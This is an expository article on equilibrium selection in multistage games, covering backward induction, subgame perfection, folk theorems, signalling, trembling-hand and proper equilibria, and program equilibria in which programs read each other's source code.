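# Equilibrium selection in multistage games and the prediction of interacting AI agents

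## What is a multistage game, and what does an equilibrium of one claim?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. A multistage game is such a situation played in steps, where players can base later choices on what they observed earlier. Price wars, wage bargaining and arms control talks all have this form. The standard tool for analysing these games is the Nash equilibrium, which John Nash defined in his 1950 Princeton doctoral thesis. It is a set of plans, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own plan.

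Many games have several equilibria, and multistage games often have a great many. Mailath (1997) notes in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?* that a competitive economy can also have many equilibria, but they almost always share the properties that economists study, such as efficiency. The equilibria of a game, by contrast, often differ dramatically, so it matters which one the players end up in.

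### Histories, payoffs and strategies

The textbook treatment in *Sequential Games* starts from a history, which is the record of everything every player has done so far. Play begins at the empty history. At each stage, the players choose simultaneously from the actions open to them, everyone sees the choices, and those choices are added to the history. A player with nothing to decide at some stage "waits", so the same definition covers games in which players take turns. Play stops at a terminal history, where nobody has an action left. Each terminal history has a payoff for each player, a number for how much that player values that ending. Some games can go on forever, in which case the infinite history counts as terminal. Whatever remains to be played after a given history is itself a game, called a subgame.

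The stages of a multistage game don't have to represent points in time. Selten (1994), in *Multistage Game Models and Delay Supergames*, points to a model by Kreps and Scheinkman in which two firms choose their production capacity and then their prices. A real firm could set a price before it builds a factory, but the model puts capacity first because it is the longer-term decision, which firms treat as fixed when they set prices.

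The simplest way to get a multistage game is to play one game, the stage game, again and again. The stage game that researchers have repeated more than any other is the prisoner's dilemma. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, trace it to the spring of 1950, when Al Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, was on leave at Stanford and made it up for a seminar that a psychologist had asked him to give. With the payoffs used from here on (the row player's first), it looks like this:

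| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A strategy is a complete plan that specifies what a player does after every possible history, including histories that the plan itself would never produce. In a prisoner's dilemma played twice, a strategy specifies one choice for the start and one for each of the four possible results of round one. That makes five choices, so each player has 2⁵ = 32 strategies. With three rounds, a strategy specifies 21 choices, and each player has more than two million strategies. The choices for histories that the plan would never produce matter because whether a player wants to deviate depends on what would happen after the deviation, which only a complete plan specifies.

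In long games, players also need a way to add up payoffs over time. They usually use a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, and multiply a payoff by δ once for each round they must wait for it. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 in every round forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 today, while a payoff of 5 now and 1 in every later round is worth 5 + 9 = 14. δ can also represent the probability that there will be another round. If play continues with probability 0.9 after each round, the game lasts ten rounds on average and the expected totals are the same 30 and 14. Selten's general definition includes a condition of this sort, so that a game with no fixed last round is still certain to end and its expected payoffs are well defined.

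### Best replies and Nash equilibrium

A best reply is a strategy that earns a player the most, given what the others are doing. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each is a best reply to the rest. A single round of the prisoner's dilemma has only one Nash equilibrium. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so both players defect and get 1 each, although they could have got 3 each by cooperating. Calling an outcome an equilibrium means only that no player could earn more by changing strategy alone, so the outcome may not be good for anyone.

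Some games have no equilibrium in which each player chooses one action with certainty. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, so for any pair of actions, the loser would have done better by switching. Nash allowed mixed strategies, in which a player chooses among actions with fixed probabilities (half and half in matching pennies), and proved that every game with finitely many players and actions then has at least one equilibrium. Van Damme (2002) explains in *Strategic Equilibrium* that players need not actually randomize, since the probabilities can also represent the other players' uncertainty about what a player will do.

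### An entry game and an empty threat

A firm is considering whether to enter a market that an incumbent has had to itself. If the firm stays out, it earns 0 and the incumbent earns 4. If it enters, the incumbent can accommodate it, in which case each earns 2, or fight a price war, in which case the entrant loses 1 and the incumbent earns 0. The entrant moves first and the incumbent sees the move. Written out by strategies, with the entrant's payoff first:

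| | Fight if there is entry | Accommodate if there is entry |
|---|---|---|
| **Enter** | −1, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **Stay out** | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |

Two cells are equilibria in pure strategies. In one, the firm enters and the incumbent accommodates. The firm gets 2 by entering and 0 by staying out, and once it has entered, the incumbent gets 2 by accommodating and 0 by fighting. In the other, the firm stays out because the incumbent plans to fight. The firm gets 0 instead of −1, and the incumbent gets 4 whatever its plan, because it never has to carry it out. Staying out is still a best response if the incumbent plans to fight with a probability q of at least 2/3, since entering earns the firm 2 − 3q on average, which is then no more than 0. So there are infinitely many equilibria in which the firm stays out, and an observer could not tell them apart.

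All of them are flawed. If the firm enters anyway, the incumbent gets 2 from not fighting and 0 from fighting, so it no longer has a reason to carry out its threat. *Signaling and Forward Induction in a Market Entry Context* (van Damme, 1990) traces the flaw to Nash's definition, which requires players to behave optimally only on the equilibrium path, meaning at the histories that arise when everyone follows the equilibrium. Events off that path have probability zero, so they don't affect the expected payoffs that the definition compares. But the players' own choices determine which events have probability zero, and a player can always make such an event happen by deviating.

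Reinhard Selten's 1965 remedy was to require the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. Such an equilibrium is called subgame-perfect. In a game with a last stage, one can find it by backward induction, which means solving the final decisions first, replacing them with their payoffs, and working towards the beginning. The incumbent would accommodate after entry, so the entrant gets 2 by entering and 0 by staying out, and it enters. Econlib, an online economics library, describes a similar game in which the incumbent threatens a price war. By its account, Selten chose the equilibrium with entry because the entrant thinks the sequence through and sees that a price war would be irrational for the incumbent.

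This result depends on the exact rules of the game, and small changes to them can reverse it. Suppose the incumbent can sign a contract beforehand that costs it 3 if it ever accommodates. Accommodating then earns it 2 − 3 = −1 and fighting earns 0, so it would fight, and by backward induction the entrant stays out. In a passage on bargaining that Kuhn and colleagues quote, Nash explained that a threat succeeds only if something compels the player to carry it out, because the player generally would not want to do so for its own sake. This is why the word "noncooperative" matters: game theorists reserve it for games in which players can bind themselves only through moves that the rules already contain.

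When only one player moves at a time, the game is finite and no payoffs tie, backward induction leaves exactly one equilibrium, as *Sequential Games* explains. It can do the same in some games with simultaneous moves. In a prisoner's dilemma repeated ten times, both players defect in the last round whatever happened before, so cooperating in round nine can't earn cooperation in round ten. Both therefore defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument requires a known last round. Without one, there can be many equilibria, as shown by the folk theorem, a family of results about repeated games. People may not reason backwards in this way. Selten reports that experienced subjects in finitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas cooperate until shortly before the end.

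### Why should anyone expect an equilibrium?

In a Nash equilibrium, every player's expectation about the others is correct, but the definition does not explain why it should be. Nash offered two reasons in his thesis, and Kuhn and colleagues note that neither appeared in anything else he published.

The rationalistic argument concerns players who meet once, are rational and know the full structure of the game. Suppose they also know a theory that predicts what each rational player will do. If the theory predicted anything other than a Nash equilibrium, at least one player could do better by departing from it while the others followed it. That player would depart, so the prediction would be wrong. A theory of rational play that the players know can therefore be correct only if it predicts an equilibrium.

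Nash's argument assumes that "a rational prediction should be unique". It follows that the prediction, if there is one, is an equilibrium, but not that players will reach an equilibrium just because one exists. Mailath gives the example of a team whose output depends on its laziest member. High effort pays each worker 5 if everyone makes it and 0 if somebody does not, while low effort pays 3 regardless. Everyone working hard is an equilibrium, and so is everyone slacking. Suppose Bruce works hard because he expects the others to, while Sheila slacks because she expects the others to slack. Each has reasoned correctly from their expectations and chosen a strategy that belongs to some equilibrium, yet the team is not in equilibrium. Ruling out this case requires a theory of which equilibrium rational players will expect, which, as Mailath observes, is what is in question.

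Workers in a small team could probably talk first, and it would be surprising if they then failed to settle on high effort. But an employer and a job candidate who both want a deal may disagree about the wage. Several agreements are equilibria, each side prefers a different one, and the conversation beforehand is itself a bargaining game with the same problem. Even when a game has only one equilibrium, a cautious player can have a decent reason to ignore it. Mailath notes that the equilibrium may give players no higher payoff than they could have guaranteed themselves by playing safe, while the equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee that payoff.

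Nash's other argument, which he called the mass-action interpretation, assumes far less about the players. Each role in the game has a large population, whose members are drawn at random to play the game over and over. They need not understand it; they only learn from experience which actions bring higher payoffs and gradually shift towards those. Nash argued that if the frequencies of the actions settle down, the actions still in use must be those with the highest payoffs against the prevailing frequencies, which is exactly the condition for an equilibrium. Biologists later arrived independently at a similar idea, with natural selection in place of experience. Economists took up the idea too. In *The Theory of Learning in Games*, Fudenberg and Levine treat equilibrium as the long-run outcome of learning, as an alternative to the rationalistic account.

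The mass-action argument also holds only under certain conditions. In the seminar on Nash's work, Jörgen Weibull showed that when individuals only copy strategies already in use, a population can stop changing without being in equilibrium, because nobody tries a better strategy that is missing. Multistage games add another difficulty, because players see what others did but not what they would have done in situations that never arose. A firm that always stays out of a market, for example, never learns whether the incumbent would have fought its entry. *Learning and Equilibrium* (2009), a survey of this field, notes that under such conditions learning can settle at points that are not Nash equilibria.

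Multiple equilibria undermine the rationalistic argument but not the mass-action one, where the question becomes which equilibrium the population will reach. Suppose Mailath's workers meet in pairs, drawn from a large population in which a share x makes high effort. High effort then earns 5x on average and low effort earns 3, so high effort does better when x is above 0.6 and worse when it is below. If workers move towards whichever effort level earns more, a population that starts at x = 0.7 ends with everyone making high effort, and one that starts at 0.5 ends with everyone making low effort. Both outcomes are equilibria, so an observer cannot tell from the list of equilibria which to expect. The observer also needs to know where the population started and how its members adjust, which the description of the game leaves out.

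### What would count as a prediction?

Much of the disagreement about whether equilibrium "predicts" behaviour comes from using the word in different senses. In the strictest sense, a prediction names one outcome, as when backward induction in the entry game predicts that the firm enters and the incumbent accommodates. Often the analysis supports only a set of outcomes. In Mailath's team game, the pure equilibria are "all high" and "all low", which excludes a lasting mixture of Bruces and Sheilas. A weaker approach assumes only that the players are rational and know this of each other. Van Damme's handbook chapter describes the method, which is to delete every strategy that is not a best reply to anything the opponents might sensibly do, and to repeat until no more can be deleted. In the team game this deletes nothing, so the prediction allows every outcome, including the mixture, and is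 useless even though it cannot be wrong.

A forecast can also give the direction of change. If the payoff from joint high effort rises from 5 to 6, the share of hard workers above which high effort is the better choice falls from 0.6 to 0.5. An observer who doesn't know whether a population is working hard can still predict that the increase may move it towards high effort and will not move it away. Van Damme's chapter describes a broad class of games with strategic complementarities, in which players want to do more of something when others do more of it. These games have a largest and a smallest equilibrium, with any others in between, so an analyst can study how those two equilibria shift without knowing which equilibrium the players are in.

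When a game has several equilibria, we can discard some on two different grounds to reach a single outcome. Refinement discards an equilibrium because it is unreasonable in some way, as subgame perfection discards the one that rests on the incumbent's empty threat. Selection picks one equilibrium from several reasonable ones. By 1990 van Damme could write that game theorists agreed almost unanimously on subgame perfection, though he added that Ken Binmore and others had found logical difficulties in the procedure behind it. His entry game shows why refinement is not always enough. Two firms consider entering a market with room for one. A firm that enters alone earns 1, and if both enter, each loses an amount a. If firm I moves first, backward induction has it enter and firm II stay out. If they move simultaneously, there is no earlier move to reason back from, and three equilibria remain: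 firm I enters alone, firm II enters alone, or each enters with probability 1/(1 + a). The first two involve no threats or mistakes, and each firm's choice is the only sensible one given the other's, so predicting which firm enters requires a further principle.

Applied work often combines subgame perfection with further selection criteria, which makes it easy to credit subgame perfection with results that depend on those criteria. In Selten's 1973 model of cartels, firms decide whether to join cartel talks, then bargain over quotas, then set output. The model predicts that up to four competitors always form a cartel and that with six or more the chance is below 2 per cent. Selten lists it among the models that need selection criteria beyond subgame perfection, in this case symmetry between the firms and a local form of efficiency.

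## Why do multistage games have so many equilibria?

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Now suppose the two players know that they will play one more game afterwards, a stag hunt. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
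| **Hare** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

A player who expects the other to play Stag does best by playing Stag (6 instead of 5), and one who expects Hare does best by playing Hare (3 instead of 0). So the stag hunt has two equilibria in pure strategies, worth 6 and 3 to each player. Hare is the safer choice for a player who is unsure what the other will do. Risk dominance is the precise version of this idea in theories of equilibrium selection.

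### A later equilibrium as a reward

Suppose payoffs in both stages count equally, and both players adopt the same plan: cooperate first, then choose Stag if both cooperated and Hare otherwise. Following the plan earns 3 + 6 = 9, while defecting earns 5 + 3 = 8, so neither player wants to defect. The plan is also subgame-perfect, because it leads to an equilibrium of the stag hunt whatever happened in the first stage. A player who expects the other to choose Hare wants to choose Hare too, whereas the incumbent in the entry game would have had to hurt itself to carry out its threat.

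We can count the equilibria of this small game. The first stage has four possible results, and after each one the players can go on to Stag or to Hare, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possible continuation plans. For each plan, one adds the second-stage payoffs to the first-stage payoffs and looks for first-stage choices from which neither player gains by deviating. This gives 20 subgame-perfect equilibria in pure strategies, on five different paths of play:

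| First stage | Second stage | Total payoffs | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | Stag | 9, 9 | 2 |
| Only the row player cooperates | Stag | 6, 11 | 4 |
| Only the column player cooperates | Stag | 11, 6 | 4 |
| Both defect | Stag | 7, 7 | 8 |
| Both defect | Hare | 4, 4 | 2 |

In one of the unequal paths, the row player cooperates and gets 0 while the other player defects and gets 5. The row player still has no reason to defect, because in this equilibrium mutual defection leads to Hare. Cooperating earns 0 + 6 = 6 over the two stages, and defecting earns 1 + 3 = 4. If second-stage choices could not depend on the first stage, only the two paths that begin with mutual defection would remain. The other three exist because the players can reward or punish earlier actions by choosing between later equilibria, and the rules of the game don't determine which actions they reward.

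The players may not carry out the punishment. After a defection, each would get 6 from Stag and only 3 from Hare, so if they can talk at that point, they will be tempted to play Stag anyway. But if they expect to skip the punishment, they will defect in the first stage and end up with 7 each instead of 9. Benoit and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, studied equilibria that are immune to this kind of renegotiation. As the game gets longer, the set of payoffs from these equilibria shrinks to a single point or to a connected part of the efficient frontier, where no player can gain without another losing.

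### Permanent retaliation

A single round of the prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so when the game is repeated ten times, the players have no second equilibrium to use as a reward for cooperating. They defect in the last round, and therefore in every earlier one. Without a last round, the players can always threaten to stop cooperating. The simplest strategy that does this is to cooperate until anyone defects, then defect forever. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, points out that under this strategy even the player who defected first must keep defecting. This makes the strategy subgame-perfect, since defecting is the best reply to someone who will defect forever.

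A defection gains 5 − 3 = 2 at once and loses 3 − 1 = 2 in every later round. With discount factor δ, those losses are worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today, so cooperation survives if 2δ/(1 − δ) is at least 2. The threshold is

δ = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Players can sustain mutual cooperation if δ, the probability of another round, is at least 0.5. A harsher punishment could not lower this threshold, because a player can always get at least 1 per round by defecting. Some other patterns work at a lower δ. If the players take turns being exploited, the player about to be exploited expects 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on, which is better than getting 1 every round once δ exceeds 0.25.

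Not every strategy that punishes defection is subgame-perfect. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last action. Two players who use it are in a Nash equilibrium if δ is at least 2/3. But after a single defection, tit-for-tat makes each player's payoff alternate between 5 and 0 forever. If δ is above 2/3, the victim would do better to overlook the defection and get 3 in every round.

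Patient players can also sustain arrangements in which one exploits the other. With δ = 0.9, suppose the column player always cooperates while the row player defects every other round, and any departure triggers permanent defection. The row player averages roughly 4 per round and the column player roughly 1.5. The column player does badly but still has no reason to deviate, because the one-time gain from defecting doesn't make up for getting only 1 per round afterward.

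All these arrangements require strategies that depend on the past. Burkov and Chaib-draa (2013) noted in *Repeated games for multiagent systems* that most learning algorithms for artificial agents at the time converged to behaviour that ignores history. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, such agents can only reach mutual defection, however patient they are.

### The folk theorem

The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it before anyone could say who had proved it first. It uses the ideas of feasible payoffs and minmax payoffs. A combination of payoffs is feasible if the players can reach it on average by mixing the outcomes of the stage game over time. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to when the player anticipates their punishment and responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma used as the running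 example, it is 1.

*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proved the theorem for subgame-perfect equilibria with discounting. For any feasible payoffs that give each of two players more than their minmax payoff, some subgame-perfect equilibrium has exactly those average payoffs if the discount factor δ is close enough to 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, these payoffs fill a region with corners at (1, 1), (3, 3), (4⅓, 1) and (1, 4⅓).

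An easy proof punishes any deviator with their minmax payoff forever. This gives a Nash equilibrium, but carrying out the punishment may hurt the punishers so much that they would rather not. James Friedman had avoided the problem by having players return to an equilibrium of the stage game after a deviation. Nobody then has a reason to abandon the punishment, but the method only reaches payoffs above those of the stage-game equilibrium. A game that Fudenberg and Maskin use, with its actions relabelled, has more:

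| | Work | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| **Work** | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| **Sabotage** | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Working is better whatever the other player does, so in a single round both players work and each gets 1. But either player can hold the other to 0 by sabotaging, so by the folk theorem, patient players who repeat the game can be stuck in an equilibrium that pays them far less than 1. Suppose that each round a public random device signals both to work with probability 3/4 and to sabotage with probability 1/4, for an average payoff of 0.5 each. For this to be an equilibrium, something must deter players from working when the device calls for sabotage.

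If one player sabotages alone to punish the other, the punished player gets 0 and the punisher gets −2. The punisher therefore needs the threat of a worse punishment for not punishing, whoever carries out that threat needs a worse one still, and so on. Ever longer punishments can provide these threats if players don't discount future payoffs, but with discounting, distant rounds count for too little to sustain them.

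In Fudenberg and Maskin's solution, both players punish each other for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the original pattern. If either player deviates during the punishment, it restarts. With δ = 0.9, one round of joint sabotage is enough here. A player who sabotages when the pattern calls for it gets −1 now and an average of 0.5 per round afterward. Those later payoffs are worth 5 at the start of the next round, so the total is −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5. A player who works instead gets 0 now and then faces the punishment round, which is also worth 3.5 from its start, for a total of 0.9 × 3.5 = 3.15. The same calculation shows that neither player gains by skipping the punishment. Each player therefore sabotages because the other would respond to honest work with more sabotage, and repetition leaves both worse off than a single round would.

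With three or more players, mutual punishment may be impossible. Suppose three players each pick one of two options, and everyone gets 1 if all three match and 0 otherwise. Any two can hold the third to 0 by picking different options. Yet Fudenberg and Maskin show that no subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game averages less than 1/4, however patient the players are. All three players always get the same payoff, so nobody can reward the punishers without also rewarding the deviator. The theorem therefore requires that payoffs can vary independently across players. Players who punish a deviator can then receive a small bonus afterwards.

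When players are patient, we learn very little from showing that a behaviour is consistent with equilibrium. Rasmusen concludes that it is meaningless to claim that a particular behaviour arises in a subgame-perfect equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game, which goes a little too far. The theorem still excludes payoffs below the minmax level, and for a given δ the set of equilibria can be much smaller than the limiting set, as the 0.5 threshold shows.

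### Long games that do end

Games with a finite number of rounds can also have many equilibria. If a single stag hunt follows a hundred rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, players can cooperate in all hundred rounds in equilibrium, because anyone who defects gains only 2 and loses at least 3 in the stag hunt. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved a general version for a stage game repeated a known number of times. Under weak conditions, a subgame-perfect equilibrium of a long enough game can come as close as desired to any feasible average payoffs above the minmax level. The stage game needs more than one equilibrium, so that play in the final rounds can reward or punish earlier play. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, later determined exactly when this is possible.

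The finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma fails this condition, but a little doubt about the other player can take the place of a second equilibrium. Suppose each player has probability ε of being a "crazy" type who is committed to permanent retaliation, whatever the payoffs. A sane player with n rounds left gets at most 5 + (n − 1) by defecting now, if defection by both follows. By cooperating until the other defects, the player gets 3n against a crazy opponent and at least n − 1 against a sane one. Cooperating is therefore better if

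3nε + (n − 1)(1 − ε) > n + 4, or n > (5 − ε)/(2ε).

With ε = 0.01, this holds whenever at least 250 rounds remain. In a game of 10,000 rounds, a one per cent chance of meeting a retaliator is enough to support an equilibrium in which sane players cooperate in almost every round.

Models with a particular kind of crazy type often have few equilibria, but Fudenberg and Maskin show that this is due to the choice of type. In two-player games, they can recover the whole range of payoffs in the infinite-horizon folk theorem by varying what the crazy type does, while keeping its probability as small as they like. An analyst who wants one prediction therefore has to know which kind of irrationality the players suspect in each other.

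### What the players can observe

So far we have assumed that the players see every action. In many relationships, they only see a result that depends partly on luck. A firm may notice that prices have fallen without knowing whether a rival cut them secretly or demand was weak. Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, found conditions under which the folk theorem still holds. The central condition is that there are actions from which no deviation by one player produces the same distribution of public results as a deviation by another. If either partner's laziness would reduce joint output in exactly the same way, low output doesn't show which partner to punish. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) also aims to extend the theorem to imperfect observation, using a weaker notion of equilibrium that requires nearly optimal play only after histories that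 the strategies make likely.

The players' actions can also change the stage game. Two fleets that share a fishing ground affect next year's stock as well as this year's catch. In 1995, Prajit Dutta proved a folk theorem for such games, which are called stochastic games. The theorem requires, among other conditions, that the feasible payoffs and minmax payoffs of very patient players don't depend on the starting state. This condition holds if a depleted stock can recover, but it can fail if one bad year destroys the stock permanently.

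### Beliefs after a surprise

Some games have many equilibria even though they end after two moves. In a signalling game, the player who moves first knows something the other doesn't. Suppose a worker is able with probability 0.6 and decides whether to take a course that teaches nothing. The employer sees the decision but not the worker's ability, then chooses whether to hire the worker. Being hired raises the worker's payoff by 3. Taking the course lowers an able worker's payoff by 1 and any other worker's by 2. The employer gains 1 from hiring an able worker and loses 1 from hiring any other.

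In one equilibrium, nobody takes the course and the employer hires everyone, since the average worker is worth hiring. In another, everyone takes the course and the employer hires only those who did. The employer would regard a worker without the course as probably not able, so workers would rather pay for the course than be turned down. Because everyone takes it, the employer learns nothing about anyone from the course and never sees evidence against its view of those who skip it.

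Bayes' rule can't correct this view because it updates beliefs only after events that had some chance of happening, and in this equilibrium skipping the course had none. *Sequential Games* notes that, in general, players who observe something they had thought impossible form new beliefs that the rules of conditional probability don't constrain. Here, any belief that gives the worker less than an even chance of being able supports the equilibrium. Subgame perfection doesn't rule it out either, because an employer who doesn't know the worker's ability is not at the start of a subgame. Later refinements limit what players may believe after a surprise.

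### Programs that read each other

Repetition lets players respond to each other's actions. They wouldn't need it if they could respond directly to each other's strategies, as they can in a program game. In such a game, each player submits a computer program that takes the other program's source code as input and outputs an action. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the idea to Howard in 1988 and its further development to Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004.

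Suppose a program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1 instead of 3. Tennenholtz used this idea to prove a full folk theorem, in which programs can sustain any feasible payoffs above the minmax level in a game played once. Everyday commitments sometimes work similarly. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of sellers who promise to match any competitor's price, which can make the monopoly price each seller's best choice.

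The identical-text program is fragile, since an extra space in the code can cause defection. A program could instead simulate its opponent and respond to what it does, but two programs that simulate each other may never finish. Caspar Oesterheld solved this by having the program skip the simulation with a small probability, so that the chain of simulations eventually ends. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) proves a folk theorem for simulating programs that share a source of randomness, and shows that without one, such programs cannot achieve every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem.

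Another program, DupocBot, searches for proofs up to a certain length and cooperates only if it finds one that its opponent will cooperate with it. Critch, Dennis and Russell showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if they may search for long enough proofs, even though this seems circular. Unlike the identical-text program, DupocBot can cooperate with programs written differently from itself.

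All these results assume that programs see each other's full code. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study programs that see less. In their model, a program receives a probability distribution over the programs that its opponent might be. They prove that if each player can always swap their program for one that looks the same to the opponent but takes a different action, the outcomes of the pure equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. Partial information about the other program therefore helps to sustain cooperation only if it reveals something about how that program will act.

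Duclaux and colleagues then computed the equilibria of a prisoner's dilemma with eight programs. They varied transparency, which is how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity the information removes. They also varied how confident a program had to be, before cooperating, that it would cooperate with the same opponent under full information. When programs required 80 per cent confidence and the information reflected similarities in behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared at 0.48. The threshold was 0.14 when programs required 50 per cent confidence, and programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

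The exact thresholds depend on those eight programs and on an assumption about an open problem in logic, which decides how two of the pairings turn out. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but no longer at a single threshold. The general theorem is less sensitive to these choices. So is the result that mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, even though seeing more of the other program can add cooperative equilibria.

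### Games with only one equilibrium

Backward induction leaves only one equilibrium in some multistage games, such as finite games with one mover at a time and no tied payoffs. Every later choice in these games is already settled, so no player can use it as a reward or punishment. A tie can leave a later choice open. If a price war in the entry game left the incumbent with 2, the same as accommodating, the incumbent would be willing to do either, and both entry and staying out would be subgame-perfect outcomes.

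The finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma has simultaneous moves, but its stage game has only one equilibrium. *Applications of Repeated Games in Wireless Networks* (2015) states the general theorem that if a stage game has a unique Nash equilibrium, then repeating the game a known number of times gives a unique subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the players play the stage-game equilibrium in every round regardless of history. Work and Sabotage is therefore also harmless if it has a known last round.

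In the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, every Nash equilibrium leads to constant defection, even though Nash equilibria allow empty threats. Rasmusen's explanation is that defection is the better choice whatever the other player does, but this can't fully explain the result, because working has the same property in Work and Sabotage, which has other equilibrium outcomes. If that game lasts three rounds, there is a Nash equilibrium in which both players sabotage in the first round and work in the other two, because each threatens to sabotage for the rest of the game if the other works in the first round. A player who follows this plan gets −1 + 1 + 1 = 1, while one who works in the first round gets 0. Such a threat has no effect in the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection already gives both players their minmax payoff, the lowest payoff the other player can force on them.

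Whether a game has a known last possible round matters more than how long it is. Rasmusen contrasts a game that will end at some uncertain date before a fixed deadline with one that has a constant chance of ending after each round. In the first, cooperation unravels backward from the deadline. In the second, the expected number of remaining rounds never shrinks, so the threat of permanent retaliation can still sustain cooperation.

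Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining model has no last round, yet it has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium. Two players divide a sum of 1. One proposes a division and the other accepts or refuses. After a refusal they swap roles, and each round of delay multiplies the value of the sum by δ, which is less than 1. Let M be the most and m the least that a proposer can get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. A player who refuses becomes the proposer one round later, so refusing is worth between δm and δM. The current proposer therefore gets at most 1 − δm and at least 1 − δM. These bounds imply that M − m is no larger than δ(M − m), which is possible only if M and m are equal. Both are then 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9, the first proposer keeps about 0.53 and offers about 0.47, which the other player accepts at once.

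The folk theorem doesn't apply to this bargaining game because it is not a repeated game. Once the players agree, they have no later rounds in which to reward or punish each other, and a refusal only leads to the same game with the roles reversed. Subgame perfection is needed to narrow the outcomes, since any division can be a Nash equilibrium if both players threaten to refuse everything else. Avner Shaked showed that when three players must all agree and δ is at least 1/2, every division is a subgame-perfect outcome. If a proposer asks for too much, one of the others can refuse, and the players then move on to a division that gives that proposer nothing.

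## Which equilibria can be ruled out as irrational?

Subgame perfection removed the incumbent's empty threat from the entry game, but a small change to the rules brings the threat back. Suppose the firm can enter with either of two products, and the incumbent sees that the firm has entered but not which product it sells. The payoffs are the same as before with either product. Since the incumbent can't tell which of two histories it is in, its decision doesn't start a subgame. The equilibrium in which the firm stays out for fear of a price war is therefore subgame-perfect, even though the incumbent would still do better not to fight if the firm entered.

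From the 1970s on, game theorists proposed stricter definitions to remove such equilibria. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, describe the aim as finding self-enforcing outcomes, meaning that rational players who expect such an outcome have no reason to depart from it. An equilibrium can be self-enforcing even if another is better for everyone, for example when two players get 1 each from the first and 10 each from the second.

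### Mistakes and beliefs

Selten's solution, published in 1975, was to suppose that at each decision a player's hand may slip, with a small probability, and produce any of the available actions. Every history is then possible. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if, for some sequence of slip probabilities shrinking to zero, every planned choice remains a best reply to the slightly error-prone play of everyone else. If the firm in the two-product game sometimes enters by accident, the incumbent loses by fighting, whichever product it faces. The incumbent therefore plans to accommodate, and the firm enters.

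Selten proved that every finite game has at least one perfect equilibrium. But because the definition requires only *some* sequence of mistakes, an analyst can pick a convenient one. Suppose the second product is defective, so that the firm loses 2 by launching it and the incumbent can profitably drive it out:

| | Fight if there is entry | Accommodate if there is entry |
|---|---|---|
| **Enter with the sound product** | −1, 0 | 2, 2 |
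| **Enter with the defective product** | −2, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **Stay out** | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |

No sensible firm would launch the defective product, since staying out is always better. Yet adding this option can make the incumbent's threat to fight credible. If the firm is more than twice as likely to launch the defective product by mistake as the sound one, fighting earns the incumbent more than accommodating, so the firm stays out. As van Damme points out, an option that no rational player would use should not affect which outcomes are self-enforcing.

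In 1978, Roger Myerson proposed proper equilibrium, which assumes that players try harder to avoid worse mistakes. Whenever one strategy earns a player less than another, the player uses it at most ε times as often, and ε shrinks to zero. If the incumbent fights, the firm loses 2 by entering with the defective product and 1 by entering with the sound one, so entering with the defective product is a much rarer mistake. The incumbent should therefore expect the sound product if it sees the firm enter, and accommodate. The equilibrium in which the firm stays out is perfect but not proper.

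Another odd feature of perfect equilibrium is that players worry about their own future mistakes as well as other people's. Hillas and Kohlberg give an example by Jean-François Mertens. Two people agree on what the right decision is and vote on which of them should make it. If each votes for the other, the right decision happens automatically, and if each votes for themselves, a coin decides who is in charge. Voting for yourself and then choosing correctly is never worse than any other plan, and sometimes better. But in every perfect equilibrium at least one person votes for the other, because someone at least as error-prone as the other prefers to hand over the decision. In 1984, van Damme removed this feature by defining quasi-perfect equilibrium, in which players allow only for the mistakes of others. He also proved that a proper equilibrium of a table of strategies is quasi-perfect in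 every multistage game that has that table.

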